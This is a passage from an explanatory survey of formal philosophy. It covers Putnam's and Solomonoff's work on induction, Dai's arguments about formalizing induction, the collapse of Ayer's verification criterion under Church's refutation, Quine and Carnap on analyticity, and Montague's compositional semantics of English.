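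*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that green things look alike to us because recognizing them was useful to our ancestors. It adds that image-recognition networks rely on some features that people cannot make sense of, so Goodman's question about which features to project into the future now arises in engineering. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a solution must explain why scientists accept some models as legitimate and not others that fit the data equally well, and that ruling out only "grue" is not enough.

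### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in a 1963 paper that Carnap's project could not succeed with any language or any rule. He thought an adequate method should eventually pick up every pattern that a computer could generate, and that people should be able to compute its predictions. He proved that no method meets both conditions.

Suppose a program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. We can build a sequence it predicts badly by running the program at every step and writing down the symbol with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. A computer can generate this sequence, because it only has to run the program. But the program never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, however much of the sequence it has read.

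The λ rule with λ = 2 fails on a very simple sequence, in which each symbol is the one the rule gives the lower probability, and ties go to 0. The two symbols tie at the start, so the first is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second is 1. The counts are now equal again, so the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A program that also checked for alternation would detect this pattern, but some other sequence would defeat that program.

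Carnap replied that his published methods were for things in no particular order. For ordered things, he would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it. Putnam's example was a law that the items at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Sterkenburg finds the first reply rather weak, because Carnap had acknowledged elsewhere that inductive logic would have to take order into account. The second reply is reasonable and covers alternation, but it assumes something about what the world is like. Putnam's theorem implies that every computable method must make some such assumption.

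Putnam's own suggestion was to list the hypotheses that people actually propose and, at each point, accept the first one that fits all the data so far. If a true computable hypothesis ever gets onto the list, this method eventually settles on it. The method depends on people to think of the hypotheses, which was Putnam's main point, because he did not believe that anyone could get from observations to good predictions without theories.

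### How Carnap's goals changed

Carnap never thought it possible or necessary to prove that induction must succeed. He thought one could only compare methods by how well they serve a purpose. But he expected less from logic over time. In 1950 he singled out one measure of confirmation, though he expected that people would find better ones. Two years later he had infinitely many and treated the choice among them as practical. He later preferred to choose on theoretical grounds.

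Carnap's last papers, published in 1971 and 1980, let different kinds start with different weights. They also add distances between properties, such as shades of colour, so that seeing dark blue birds can raise the probability of seeing light blue ones. This deals with the problem about analogy, but the user has to choose more numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a move towards Bayesians, such as Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey, who accept any prior that obeys the axioms. Carnap never gave up the requirement to treat individual things alike.

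### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff studied with Carnap in Chicago around 1951. He liked the idea of going directly from data to predictions, but thought Carnap's starting weights depended too much on the language. In 1964 he proposed deriving the weights from computer programs instead.

Write all the data as a string x of 0s and 1s. Take a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, and toss a fair coin to produce its program bit by bit. The prior probability M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x:

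M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p that make U print a string starting with x

Here p ends with the last bit that U reads before it finishes printing x. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Short programs count for much more than long ones. If only two programs fit the data, a 20-bit one that prints 0 next and a 30-bit one that prints 1 next, the odds in favour of 0 are 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff's method also keeps every explanation that fits the data, an idea that *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an overview of the field, credits to the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus.

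The main theorem about M limits how often it can predict badly. Suppose a program of 20 bits produces the data. Then M always gives the data so far a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, since that program alone contributes that much. Each time M gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the data so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most 20 times, even if the data go on forever. Similarly, if a computable process generates partly random data, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

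So Solomonoff's method meets the first of Putnam's conditions and must therefore fail the second. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and the halting problem makes this impossible in general. The estimate of M(x) rises as more programs are run, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it may go up or down. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that nobody can be sure the next approximation to the prediction will be better than the last.

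### Which machine, and why simplicity?

There are infinitely many universal machines, and how long a program must be depends on which one runs it. Solomonoff's defenders point out that any universal machine can run another's programs if it is given a translator. If the translator is 100 bits long, no program needs to be more than 100 bits longer on the second machine. But for any given string, we can choose two machines whose shortest programs for it differ in length by as much as we like. On some machines the program for "all emeralds are grue" is very short and the one for "all emeralds are green" is very long, so Goodman's problem returns as the problem of which machine to choose.

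A common reply is that the predictions of different machines converge as the data accumulate. Another, to the objection that nobody can compute M, is that people can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can consistently give both replies. Every computable approximation misses some computable patterns, by Putnam's theorem, and two approximations may miss different ones. If they do, their predictions are not guaranteed to converge, and the same evidence may even move them further apart. Treating the approximation as only a tool for estimating one's real prior, M, does not clearly avoid the problem, because it is hard to see how a brain or a computer could have a prior that it cannot compute.

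Some people have also taken Solomonoff's theorem as a proof that Occam's razor works. The method favours simple explanations and is reliable, so favouring simple explanations appears to be reliable. Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that this argument is circular. The theorem holds because every computable process gets some weight, and it would still hold if the weights had nothing to do with program length. It also covers only data that a computable process generates, so it shows only that someone who assumes the world is computable will do well if it is.

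Every prior favours simplicity in a weak sense. If one lists infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses from simplest to most complex, their probabilities must eventually become tiny, since they cannot add up to more than 1. But the same is true of a list in any other order, including one that puts a "grue" hypothesis first.

A better argument for simplicity comes from statistical learning theory. Suppose someone records 20 tosses of a coin and then looks for a rule that would have predicted them all. Out of a million arbitrary rules, probably about one will fit by luck. With only ten rules, the chance that any will fit by luck is about 1 in 100,000, so a perfect fit would be evidence for the rule. This is a reason to choose from a small set of rules, whether or not the truth is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a recent paper by Sterkenburg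 that defends Occam's razor in this way, but objects that the argument's relevance to decisions is obscure. The argument also does not determine which small set to use, so someone could choose one that contains "grue".

### Dai's arguments that induction cannot be formalized

Wei Dai has argued that any formal definition of induction leaves out something we would count as reasonable belief. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who sell black boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can, and it never makes a mistake. Many people are ready to believe the aliens, but the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff's prior. That prior gives zero probability to anything uncomputable, so the AI concludes that the box has been right by chance every time.

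One could replace U with a machine that can solve the halting problem, but that machine would be unable to solve some harder problem, and the aliens could sell a box for that one. Dai also tried measuring simplicity by the length of a description in set theory instead of a program. By Tarski's theorem, set theory cannot define truth for its own statements, so a box that correctly judges every statement of set theory would have no description in that language, and its prior probability would again be zero. Dai thinks such a box is very unlikely but not impossible.

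The second argument, in Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, adapts Berry's paradox. In that paradox, the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words" seems to name that number in under twenty words. Let P be any proposed universal prior, and let ε be an extremely small number that is easy to write down. Let x be the first object, in some fixed order, for which P(x) is less than ε. This description of x is short, so x should not be that improbable. But P(x) is less than ε by definition, so P is not the right prior.

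Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The description of x does not help anyone compute x, so Solomonoff's method rightly ignores it. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might allow somebody to build a device that finds x and shows it to us.
- The description of x includes a description of P, which may be long. This doesn't help much, because one can choose an ε that is tiny even in comparison with 2^(−length) for the whole description.
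- A box that knew every truth about the universe would know truths about itself, which leads to the liar paradox, so it deserves zero probability. Dai answered that the box need only judge statements in one formal language, and that the universe could be richer than anything that language describes.
- Solomonoff's method can learn to use the aliens' box without believing in it. "When the box says that a program runs forever, expect it never to stop" is a computable rule, and it would soon have a good record.

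The last objection seems the strongest. It means that the AI in the story would trust the box in practice, at least about programs that people can run and watch. This suggests that Solomonoff's method would often be good enough for practical purposes even if its beliefs are wrong, which Dai had asked about separately. But Dai's original question was about what the AI should believe, and the objection does not answer it. If someone asked the AI whether physics could be uncomputable, it would still answer with a definite no, whatever the evidence.

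Dai wanted a method that gives some probability to a truth-telling box for every formal language. A commenter replied that none of those languages can define truth for the whole collection. Dai agreed that the difficulty affects more than Solomonoff's method. The 2005 post had left open whether induction is impossible to formalize, nobody has yet found the right formalism, or our intuitions are wrong. Another reader of the later post remarked that people have the same limits as Solomonoff's method, and more. That may be true, but people can notice a gap in a definition and change it, which a fixed prior does not allow.

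### Statistics and machine learning today

Carnap's rule is now an ordinary tool. Statisticians derive it from a symmetric Dirichlet prior, a standard way to spread probability over the possible frequencies of k kinds. Programmers use it when they add a small constant to every word count so that a word that has not appeared yet does not get probability zero. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026), which corrects a theorem about how much learning systems need to memorize, uses the rule as a test case for its formulas. Statisticians have also extended Johnson's postulate to cases where the number of kinds is not known in advance, such as species in a rainforest. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) describes methods in which the probability of a new species depends only on how many animals and species have been seen so far.

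The rule also predicts ordered data better if one keeps separate counts of what follows each symbol. In the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., a 1 follows every 0, so after ten such cases the rule with λ = 2 gives a probability of 11/12 that a 1 will follow the next 0. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) proves that a simplified version of Mamba, a type of neural network for sequences, can reproduce this method exactly, and reports that trained networks develop the structures used in the proof.

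Solomonoff's prior has become a popular way to think about why large neural networks work so well. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that networks with random settings tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly, and noted a similarity to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important but that the comparison adds little. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if one chooses a suitable universal machine, so being an approximation doesn't set a method apart. It is more useful to find out what a network's inductive biases are and which kinds of data they suit.

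*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies how much worse a predictor can do when it only approximates the ideal one. It treats a language model as a predictor trained on a mixture of tasks, each weighted by how common it is. For a task with a weight of one in a million, an ideal predictor's total error is at most around 20, however long the task goes on. But if a model's error, averaged over all tasks by weight, is 0.01 bits above the ideal, its total error on that task can be around 10,000. This can happen when the model predicts well except after some rare opening, where it starts to guess at random. Good average results are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on an unusual task, and the analysis supports giving models extra training data for rare but important tasks.

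## Meaningfulness: the verification criterion

Carnap designed his inductive logic to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, but some claims seem to have no connection with evidence. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer quoted an example from a book on metaphysics, which said that the Absolute (a name for ultimate reality) "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not think of any observation that would help decide whether this is true. He concluded that the sentence doesn't state anything, so it is neither true nor false.

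Ayer was following the logical empiricists, whose movement grew around a group of philosophers and scientists in 1920s Vienna, including Carnap. They recognized two kinds of meaningful statement. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried" and the truths of mathematics, are true because of what their words mean. Factual statements are true or false because of what the world is like, and must have some connection with experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap objected to metaphysics partly because metaphysicians often disagreed even about how to judge their theories. With an exact test for factual content, philosophers could have dropped such disputes without settling them.

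The test was meant to cover anything people could observe in principle. In 1936 no rocket could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer thought it meaningful to say that there were mountains there, because he knew what somebody would see if it were true.

### Tests that excluded science

One simple test is whether a finite list of observation sentences, such as "this swan is white", could prove a statement. "Arsenic is poisonous" fails this test, because it covers all the arsenic there will ever be. Another test is whether such a list could disprove a statement. "There is a red swan somewhere" fails this second test, although its negation, "no swan is red", passes.

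One could also count a statement as meaningful if observations could either prove or disprove it. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes that draws on a book by Scott Soames, points out that many statements containing both "every" and "some" still fail this test. An example is "every metal melts at some temperature". Observations can't prove it, because no finite list of them covers every piece of metal. To disprove it, one would have to show that some metal doesn't melt at any of infinitely many temperatures. Statements about electrons fail too, because physicists infer electrons from what they observe, and no list of observations entails that electrons exist.

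### Ayer's criterion of 1936

Ayer decided to require only that some observation be relevant to whether a statement is true. "Relevant" is vague, so in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) he also gave an exact version. A statement S has factual content if there are an observation sentence O and some other premises P such that

- S and P together entail O, and
- P alone does not entail O.

Suppose S is "electrons are flowing through this wire" and P is "if electrons are flowing through this wire, the needle will move". Together they entail that the needle will move. P alone does not entail this, so S passes, as it should.

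Unfortunately, Ayer put no restriction on P, so the same method works for any S:

1. S and "if S then O" together entail O.
2. "If S then O" alone does not entail O.

For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes because, together with "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", it entails "this is red". Isaiah Berlin had published a similar case by 1939, deriving "I dislike this logical problem" from "this logical problem is green" and "I dislike whatever is green". Ayer accepted in the second edition of his book, in 1946, that every statement passes, and gave the two-line argument himself.

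*Ayer's First Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (Lewis 1988) points out a gap in that argument. Line 2 is false whenever "S or O" is analytic. For example, when S is "this is not red" and O is "this is red", "if S then O" entails O, at least with Frege's "if".

Lewis repaired the argument by considering two cases. If "S or O" is not analytic for some observation sentence O, the argument works with that O. Otherwise, "S or O" is analytic for every observation sentence O, including two that cannot both be true, such as "this is red all over" and "this is green all over". Since at least one of those two must be false, S must be true whatever the world is like. S is therefore analytic, and Ayer already counted analytic statements as meaningful.

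Lewis lists several philosophers who had endorsed Ayer's version without noticing the gap. But Kaplan had already stated the argument correctly in a 1959 talk, *Significance and Analyticity*.

### Ayer's repair and Church's refutation

In 1946 Ayer restricted the extra premises. He called a statement directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if together with some observation sentences it entails another one that they do not entail alone. A statement is indirectly verifiable if it meets two conditions:

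- Together with some other premises, it entails an observation sentence that those premises do not entail alone.
- Each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

A factual statement had to be verifiable in one of these ways. This ruled out using "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" as a premise, because no new observation followed from combining it with observations.

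Three years later Alonzo Church, who had introduced the lambda calculus, refuted the new criterion in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (Church, 1949). He needed only three observation sentences, O1, O2 and O3, none of which entails another. For any statement S, let C be

(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

The argument then has three steps:

1. C is directly verifiable. If O1 is true, the first half of C is false, so the second half must be true. C and O1 together therefore entail O3, which O1 alone does not.
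2. S and C together entail O2, because S makes the second half of C false. If C alone does not entail O2, then S is indirectly verifiable, since C is a permitted premise.
3. Suppose instead that C alone does entail O2. The second half of C is enough to make C true, so O3 and not-S together entail O2. O3 alone does not, so not-S is directly verifiable.

So for any statement S, either S or its negation meets the criterion. Few people would call a statement meaningless but its negation meaningful, so in effect the criterion excludes nothing.

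For example, let O1 be "the kettle is whistling", O2 "the cat is asleep" and O3 "it is raining". C is then "either the kettle isn't whistling and the cat is asleep, or it is raining and the Absolute is not lazy". Someone who accepts C and hears the kettle can infer that it is raining, so C is directly verifiable. Someone who accepts both C and "the Absolute is lazy" can infer that the cat is asleep. C alone doesn't entail that, so "the Absolute is lazy" passes the criterion. Nobody has any reason to believe C, but this doesn't matter because Ayer did not require the premises to be true.

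Anyone who understands "and", "or" and "not" can check this refutation. Unlike Gettier's, it doesn't depend on a judgment about a particular case, because a test that excludes nothing is useless whichever statements it was meant to exclude. The refutation was possible only because Ayer had stated his criterion exactly, as Frege had stated Law V. Kaplan remarked that such precision had put the opponents of metaphysics in a rather weak position.

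### Testing words instead of sentences

Carl Hempel raised another difficulty. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so it passes Ayer's test. If every meaningful statement is either true or false, the combined statement must be one or the other. Suppose the thing is red. Then "the Absolute is lazy" has the same truth value as the combined statement, so it is also true or false, and therefore meaningful.

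A natural reply is that a sentence with a meaningless part is itself meaningless, but this requires a test for whether the parts have meaning. Carnap had been looking for one since the 1920s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, he first required scientists to define every term by means of immediate experience, and in 1936 allowed looser links to observation. Karl Popper showed that the looser version let in some metaphysical terms and still excluded some genuine terms of physics.

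Carnap's criterion of 1956 applies to the theoretical terms of a particular theory, meaning those that do not describe anything observable. Consider a small theory with three laws:

- Everything charged moves a needle.
- Everything radioactive makes a counter click.
- A thing is blessed if and only if it is hallowed.

A theoretical term passes if there is a sentence, containing it and no other theoretical term, that entails a new observation sentence when added to the theory. Other sentences may also serve as premises if their theoretical terms have already passed. "Charged" passes because, given the theory, "everything is charged" entails that everything moves a needle. "Blessed" and "hallowed" are linked only to each other, so both fail.

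Kaplan showed how to make "blessed" pass by adding two definitions. An object x is "alpha" if x is blessed and something is charged. An object x is "beta" if x is not blessed or something is radioactive.

1. "Everything is alpha" entails that something is charged and so moves a needle. "Alpha" passes.
2. "Something is alpha" entails that something is blessed. Adding "everything is beta" then entails that something is radioactive and makes a counter click. "Beta" passes.
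3. "Something is beta" and "everything is blessed" together entail that something makes a counter click. "Blessed" passes.

Definitions only introduce abbreviations, so they should not be able to connect a word with experience. Carnap had applied his criterion only to undefined terms, and Kaplan remarked that there turned out to be a good reason for this. But one can list "alpha" and "beta" as undefined terms and turn their definitions into laws. By another of Carnap's proposals, the new theory has no more factual content than the old one.

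Kaplan's second counterexample is meant to show that the criterion also excludes too much. He replaces "charged" everywhere with "yin and yang", so that the first law becomes "everything that is both yin and yang moves a needle". The theory still makes the same predictions. But "everything is yin" has no observable consequences unless "yang" has already passed the criterion, and vice versa, so both terms fail. This objection is weaker than the first, because physicists are suspicious of quantities that have no separate observable effects and might be happy to exclude them. Richard Creath showed in 1976 how to avoid the objection by letting a group of terms pass together.

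### Later repairs

In 1986 Crispin Wright returned to testing sentences. He proposed, roughly, to count an inference only if every part of its premises contributes to it. This stops Church's argument at the first step, because "it is raining" follows from C and "the kettle is whistling" no matter which sentence replaces "the cat is asleep". Wright revised the proposal in *The verification principle: Another puncture--another patch* (1989).

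Lewis disparaged this "puncture-and-patch industry". In *The return of a demarcation problem*, Oseroff quotes Lewis's complaint that the criteria were becoming more complex and losing contact with any intuitive idea of an empirical statement. Lewis thought that even if a page-long criterion finally admitted some statements and excluded others, people would learn nothing from it.

In another essay from 1988, *Statements partly about observation*, Lewis asked what makes a statement about observation, even in part. He counted a statement as entirely about observation if its truth cannot differ between two possible worlds in which all observations are the same. One way for a statement to be partly about observation is to entail a statement that is entirely about observation and could have been false. "The Absolute is lazy" doesn't seem to entail such a statement, and Church's method can't be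 used to get one from it because this definition allows no extra premises. But "electrons are flowing through this wire" doesn't entail one either without the rest of physics.

Perhaps a single statement is the wrong thing to test. Hempel, who surveyed the attempts in 1950, already thought that a scientific statement gets its meaning from its connections with a whole theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951 and took the whole of science as the unit of empirical significance. Testing statements together is closer to how scientists test their ideas, but it makes the original goal harder to reach, because physics plus "the Absolute is lazy" makes all the predictions that physics does.

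Most philosophers today think the search for a criterion failed, but some disagree. Lutz (2013), in *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, argues that many of the criteria, including some by Ayer, Popper and Lewis, form a coherent whole. In *Carnap on Empirical Significance* (Lutz, 2014), he finds Carnap's criteria for terms almost trivial but thinks that another of Carnap's approaches succeeded, although it classifies metaphysical sentences as analytic rather than meaningless. *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication* defends James Justus's 2014 argument that philosophers had poor reasons for giving up the search, but objects that even the latest criteria exclude terms that make predictions easier to calculate but add no new predictions.

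So no accepted formal test entitles a person or an AI system to dismiss a philosophical question as meaningless. One can still ask what evidence would count for or against an answer, and be suspicious if nobody can name any.

### Does the criterion fail its own test?

Critics often apply the criterion to itself. It says that a statement is meaningful only if it is analytic or observation could bear on it. Observation does not seem able to bear on that claim, and the claim isn't obviously analytic either, since someone can deny it without misusing any English word. If it is neither, it is meaningless by its own standard.

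Ayer replied in 1946 that he intended the criterion as a definition. Carnap similarly treated rules about language as proposals, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held from 1932 that people may build any language they like if they state its rules clearly. Nobody can refute the astronomers' definition of "planet" by pointing out that it isn't an observation, and the charge that the criterion refutes itself fails for the same reason.

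But a metaphysician can reject the criterion if it is a proposal. Bertrand Russell preferred to call a sentence significant if people understand its words and the words obey the rules of syntax. His example was "Napoleon was unhappy in St. Helena", which he thought nobody could verify. Ayer could answer that a gloomy letter from Napoleon would be relevant evidence. Still, Russell's definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "meaningful", so a sentence that is meaningless in Ayer's sense may be meaningful in the ordinary one. Calling the criterion a proposal also doesn't answer Church's objection, since a proposal for separating two kinds of statement is a bad one if it classifies all statements as the same kind.

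### Quine and Carnap on "true by meaning"

The logical empiricists also needed a definition of "analytic", because mathematics would otherwise have counted as meaningless. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that the available definitions were circular.

"All bachelors are unmarried" is not a truth of logic, but it becomes one if we replace "bachelors" with the synonym "unmarried men". So we might define an analytic statement as one that we can turn into a logical truth by exchanging synonyms. Quine then asked what makes two phrases synonyms:

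- A dictionary doesn't settle it, because its authors only report which phrases people already use as synonyms.
- Perhaps synonyms are phrases that one can exchange in any sentence without affecting its truth. But if all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" pass this test in most sentences, and they differ in meaning.
- Sentences with "necessarily" do separate them. "Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried men" is true, but "necessarily, all animals with hearts have kidneys" is false. But "necessarily" has to mean something like "it is analytic that", which is what we wanted to define.

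Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people largely agree on which new examples are analytic, so they must be tracking some real distinction even if nobody can define it. This is a fair point, and Williamson takes a similar view of knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an exact test.

Carnap's reply was to define "analytic" for constructed languages. In 1952 he suggested that whoever builds a language should list its meaning postulates, such as "no bachelor is married", and that the analytic statements are those that follow from the list. By 1958 he had a general method for scientific theories, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. Take the theory "rubbed amber is charged, and charged things attract dust", in which "charged" is the only theoretical term. Carnap divides it into two statements:

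- There is some property that all rubbed amber has, and everything with that property attracts dust.
- If there is such a property, then being charged is such a property.

The first statement, which Frank Ramsey had worked out how to construct, has all the theory's observable consequences, including that rubbed amber attracts dust. The second has no observable consequences, so Carnap took it to give the meaning of "charged" and counted whatever follows from it as analytic. The method requires somebody to state the theory's axioms and decide which of its terms are observational.

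Quine had already objected that a list of a language's analytic sentences doesn't explain what "analytic" means. Nor does it show which sentences of ordinary language are analytic, since nobody wrote a list of postulates for English. For example, chemists once described atoms as indivisible. When physicists split one, did they discover that the description was false, or did they change the meaning of "atom"? Carnap suggested in 1955 that linguists could investigate such questions by asking speakers how they would use a word in imaginary cases. But the answers may depend on what the speakers believe about atoms as well as on what they mean by the word.

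The same problem arises when someone formalizes an ordinary argument and has to decide which claims to enter as definitions and which as premises. Suppose an AI system defines "pain" as "a response to injury that changes later behaviour". It can then use a few observations of injured lobsters to prove that lobsters feel pain, and Lean would accept the proof. A critic could fairly object that the question was whether such a response amounts to pain, and that the definition settles it without an argument.

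## Sentence meaning: Montague's grammar and its machine-checked version

A computer can check an ordinary argument only after someone translates it into a formal language. A person translated Anna's argument about her promise by judgment, and a bad translation would have made the proof worthless. If English had exact rules of meaning, a computer could apply them, and people could check a translation much as they check a proof.

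Richard Montague (1930–1971), an American logician who had studied under Tarski, came to think that English does have such rules, though he was sceptical at first. In a 1964 textbook, quoted in *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (Caponigro 2026), he and a colleague called a systematic study of the logic of English "either extremely laborious or impossible". Caponigro traces the change to a seminar Montague taught in Amsterdam in early 1966, on books by Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Montague seems to have felt he could do better than either. In *Universal Grammar* (Montague 1970), he saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians".

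His best-known attempt to show this is *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (Montague, 1973), usually called PTQ. It gives exact rules for a few dozen English words. Montague kept this fragment of English as simple as he could while including all the more puzzling cases of quantification and reference he knew of. The fragment doesn't include the word "true", so the liar paradox, which had made Tarski give up on everyday language, doesn't arise.

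### How "every man walks" gets its meaning

Montague's main principle, now known as compositionality, is that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. Each grammar rule therefore has a matching rule that gives the meaning of the phrases it forms.

In Frege's notation, "every man walks" is ∀x (man(x) → walk(x)), and no part of this formula corresponds to the phrase "every man". Philosophers used to conclude from such mismatches that English grammar hides the real logic of a sentence. Montague instead found a meaning for the phrase, with the help of Church's lambda notation. Putting λx in front of an expression turns it into a function of x, so (λx. x + 1)(3) is 3 + 1. The steps below follow the slightly modernized method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011):

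1. "Man" stands for the property of being a man, and "walks" for the property of walking.
2. "Every" stands for λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)). This function takes two properties in turn, and its value is "true" if everything that has the first also has the second.
3. Applying "every" to "man" puts man in place of P, which gives λQ ∀x (man(x) → Q(x)). This is the meaning of "every man", a function that is true of exactly those properties that every man has.
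4. Applying "every man" to "walks" puts walk in place of Q, which gives ∀x (man(x) → walk(x)).

Suppose the only men are Al and Bo, and Al, Bo and Cleo are walking. Then the sentence is true, but it becomes false if Bo sits down.

Names work the same way. "John" stands for λP P(John), which is true of the properties John has, so the rule that combines "every man" with "walks" also combines "John" with "walks".

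Some sentences have more than one derivation. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that there is one woman whom they all love. To get the second reading, Montague first builds "every man loves her", with "her" as a placeholder, and then replaces the placeholder with "a woman". His rules give an exact meaning for each derivation, but they don't determine which one a speaker had in mind. Even a perfect grammar of English would still produce several formal versions of many arguments, and somebody would have to choose the intended one.

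### Why ninety does not rise

"John finds a unicorn" and "John seeks a unicorn" have the same grammar, but only the first implies that unicorns exist. Montague explained the difference using Carnap's distinction between extension and intension. The extension of an expression is what it picks out in a particular possible world at a particular time. Its intension is the function that gives its extension for every world and time. The extension of "the US president" in 2010 was Barack Obama, while the intension also gives Abraham Lincoln for 1863, and other people for worlds where elections went differently. Montague treated seeking as a relation between John and the intension of "a unicorn", so "John seeks a unicorn" can be true even if there are no unicorns.

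The linguist Barbara Partee came up with a harder case:

- The temperature is ninety.
- The temperature rises.
- Therefore, ninety rises.

The conclusion of this argument is absurd, but the argument looks valid. If the temperature and ninety are the same thing, whatever is true of one should be true of the other.

Montague's solution is that the two premises are about different things. Suppose it is nine o'clock on a warm morning:

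| | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature (t) | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Ninety (n) | 90 | 90 | 90 |

"Is" compares the extensions of the two expressions, which are their values at nine o'clock. "Rises" applies to an intension, here a whole row of the table, because nothing can rise at a single instant. The argument then looks like this:

```
t(9:00) = n(9:00)     true
Rises(t)              true
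Rises(n)              false
```

The conclusion would follow if t and n were the same function, but the first premise establishes only that they agree at nine o'clock.

The linguist Ray Jackendoff objected that "the temperature is ninety" only locates the temperature on a scale and doesn't state an identity. Löbner, in *The Partee Paradox. Rising Temperatures and Numbers*, answers with a variant whose first premise clearly does state an identity. If the temperature in Chicago is the same as the temperature in Sydney, and the temperature in Chicago is rising, it doesn't follow that the temperature in Sydney is rising.

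Montague wanted a single rule for combining subjects with verbs. Since "rise" needs an intension, he let every verb take one and added postulates so that only the intension's present value matters for verbs like "walk". Löbner gives this complication as one reason later semanticists mostly left the temperature cases out of their theories.

PTQ also misses an inference that it should allow. Zimmermann (2022), in *On PTQ*, reports an example from the philosopher Anil Gupta:

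- Necessarily, the temperature is the price.
- The temperature rises.
- Therefore, the price rises.

This argument is valid in English but not in PTQ, where "temperature" can pick out a different curve at each moment. The first premise guarantees that the temperature curve and the price curve for nine o'clock agree at nine, but they may differ at ten. Requiring each noun to pick out the same curve at every moment would fix this. But PTQ is internally consistent, so Gupta could find the problem only by comparing the theory with what English speakers accept.

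### What linguists gained

Montague died at 40, before PTQ appeared. Linguists and philosophers built a new field on his work, and Partee's *Formal Semantics* (2011) describes its effects on the study of grammar, philosophy of language, computational linguistics and cognitive science.

One success is a rule for the word "ever". "No guest ever sang" is good English, but "some guest ever sang" is not. Specialists in grammar had failed to find a general rule until 1980, when William Ladusaw found one based on meaning. Roughly, "ever" is allowed only where the more general claim entails the more specific one. "No guest sang" entails "no guest sang loudly", but "some guest sang" doesn't entail "some guest sang loudly". Later researchers had to refine the rule, but it is a real discovery about English, and it depends on an exact theory of what "no" and "some" mean.

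Other sentences required changes to the theory itself. In "every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", Montague's rules can link "it" to "a donkey" only by inserting "a donkey" last. The sentence then means that some particular donkey is beaten by every farmer who owns it. The rules cannot produce the more natural reading, in which each farmer beats whatever donkey he owns. Zimmermann repeats a legend that Montague refused even to recognize this reading. In the early 1980s Hans Kamp, a former student of Montague's, and Irene Heim developed theories that can account for the reading. In such theories, which linguists call dynamic, a sentence also changes what later pronouns can refer to.

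### Word meanings and context

PTQ contains almost no information about what individual words mean. It translates "walk" as a symbol, walk′, and allows nearly any interpretation of it. Similarly, "wolf" can apply to the sheep in a model just as well as to the wolves. Montague added some postulates, such as one that equates seeking with trying to find, but someone would have to write such postulates for "pain" or "fair", which are the words philosophers argue about. Montague's method would translate "lobsters feel pain" into a formula with an unexplained symbol for pain, much like `Pressured` in Anna's argument.

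Context is a smaller problem, at least in part. Whether "I am happy" is true depends on who is speaking, so Montague proposed treating the speaker as another input, alongside the world and the time. This is now standard for words like "I" and "here". It helps less with what people convey beyond the literal meaning. For example, someone who says that some of the students passed suggests that some failed.

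### Do all necessary truths mean the same?

The most serious limit of Montague's grammar for philosophy comes from its use of possible worlds. If a sentence's meaning is its intension, then it assigns "true" or "false" to every world and time. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both true in every world and time, so they have the same meaning. Anyone who believes one should then believe the other, so the problem of logical omniscience arises for sentence meaning too.

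Many philosophical claims are necessarily true if they are true at all. An example is Gettier's conclusion that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. If he was right, his conclusion has the same intension as "2 + 2 = 4", and replacing one with the other would be a perfectly faithful translation by this standard.

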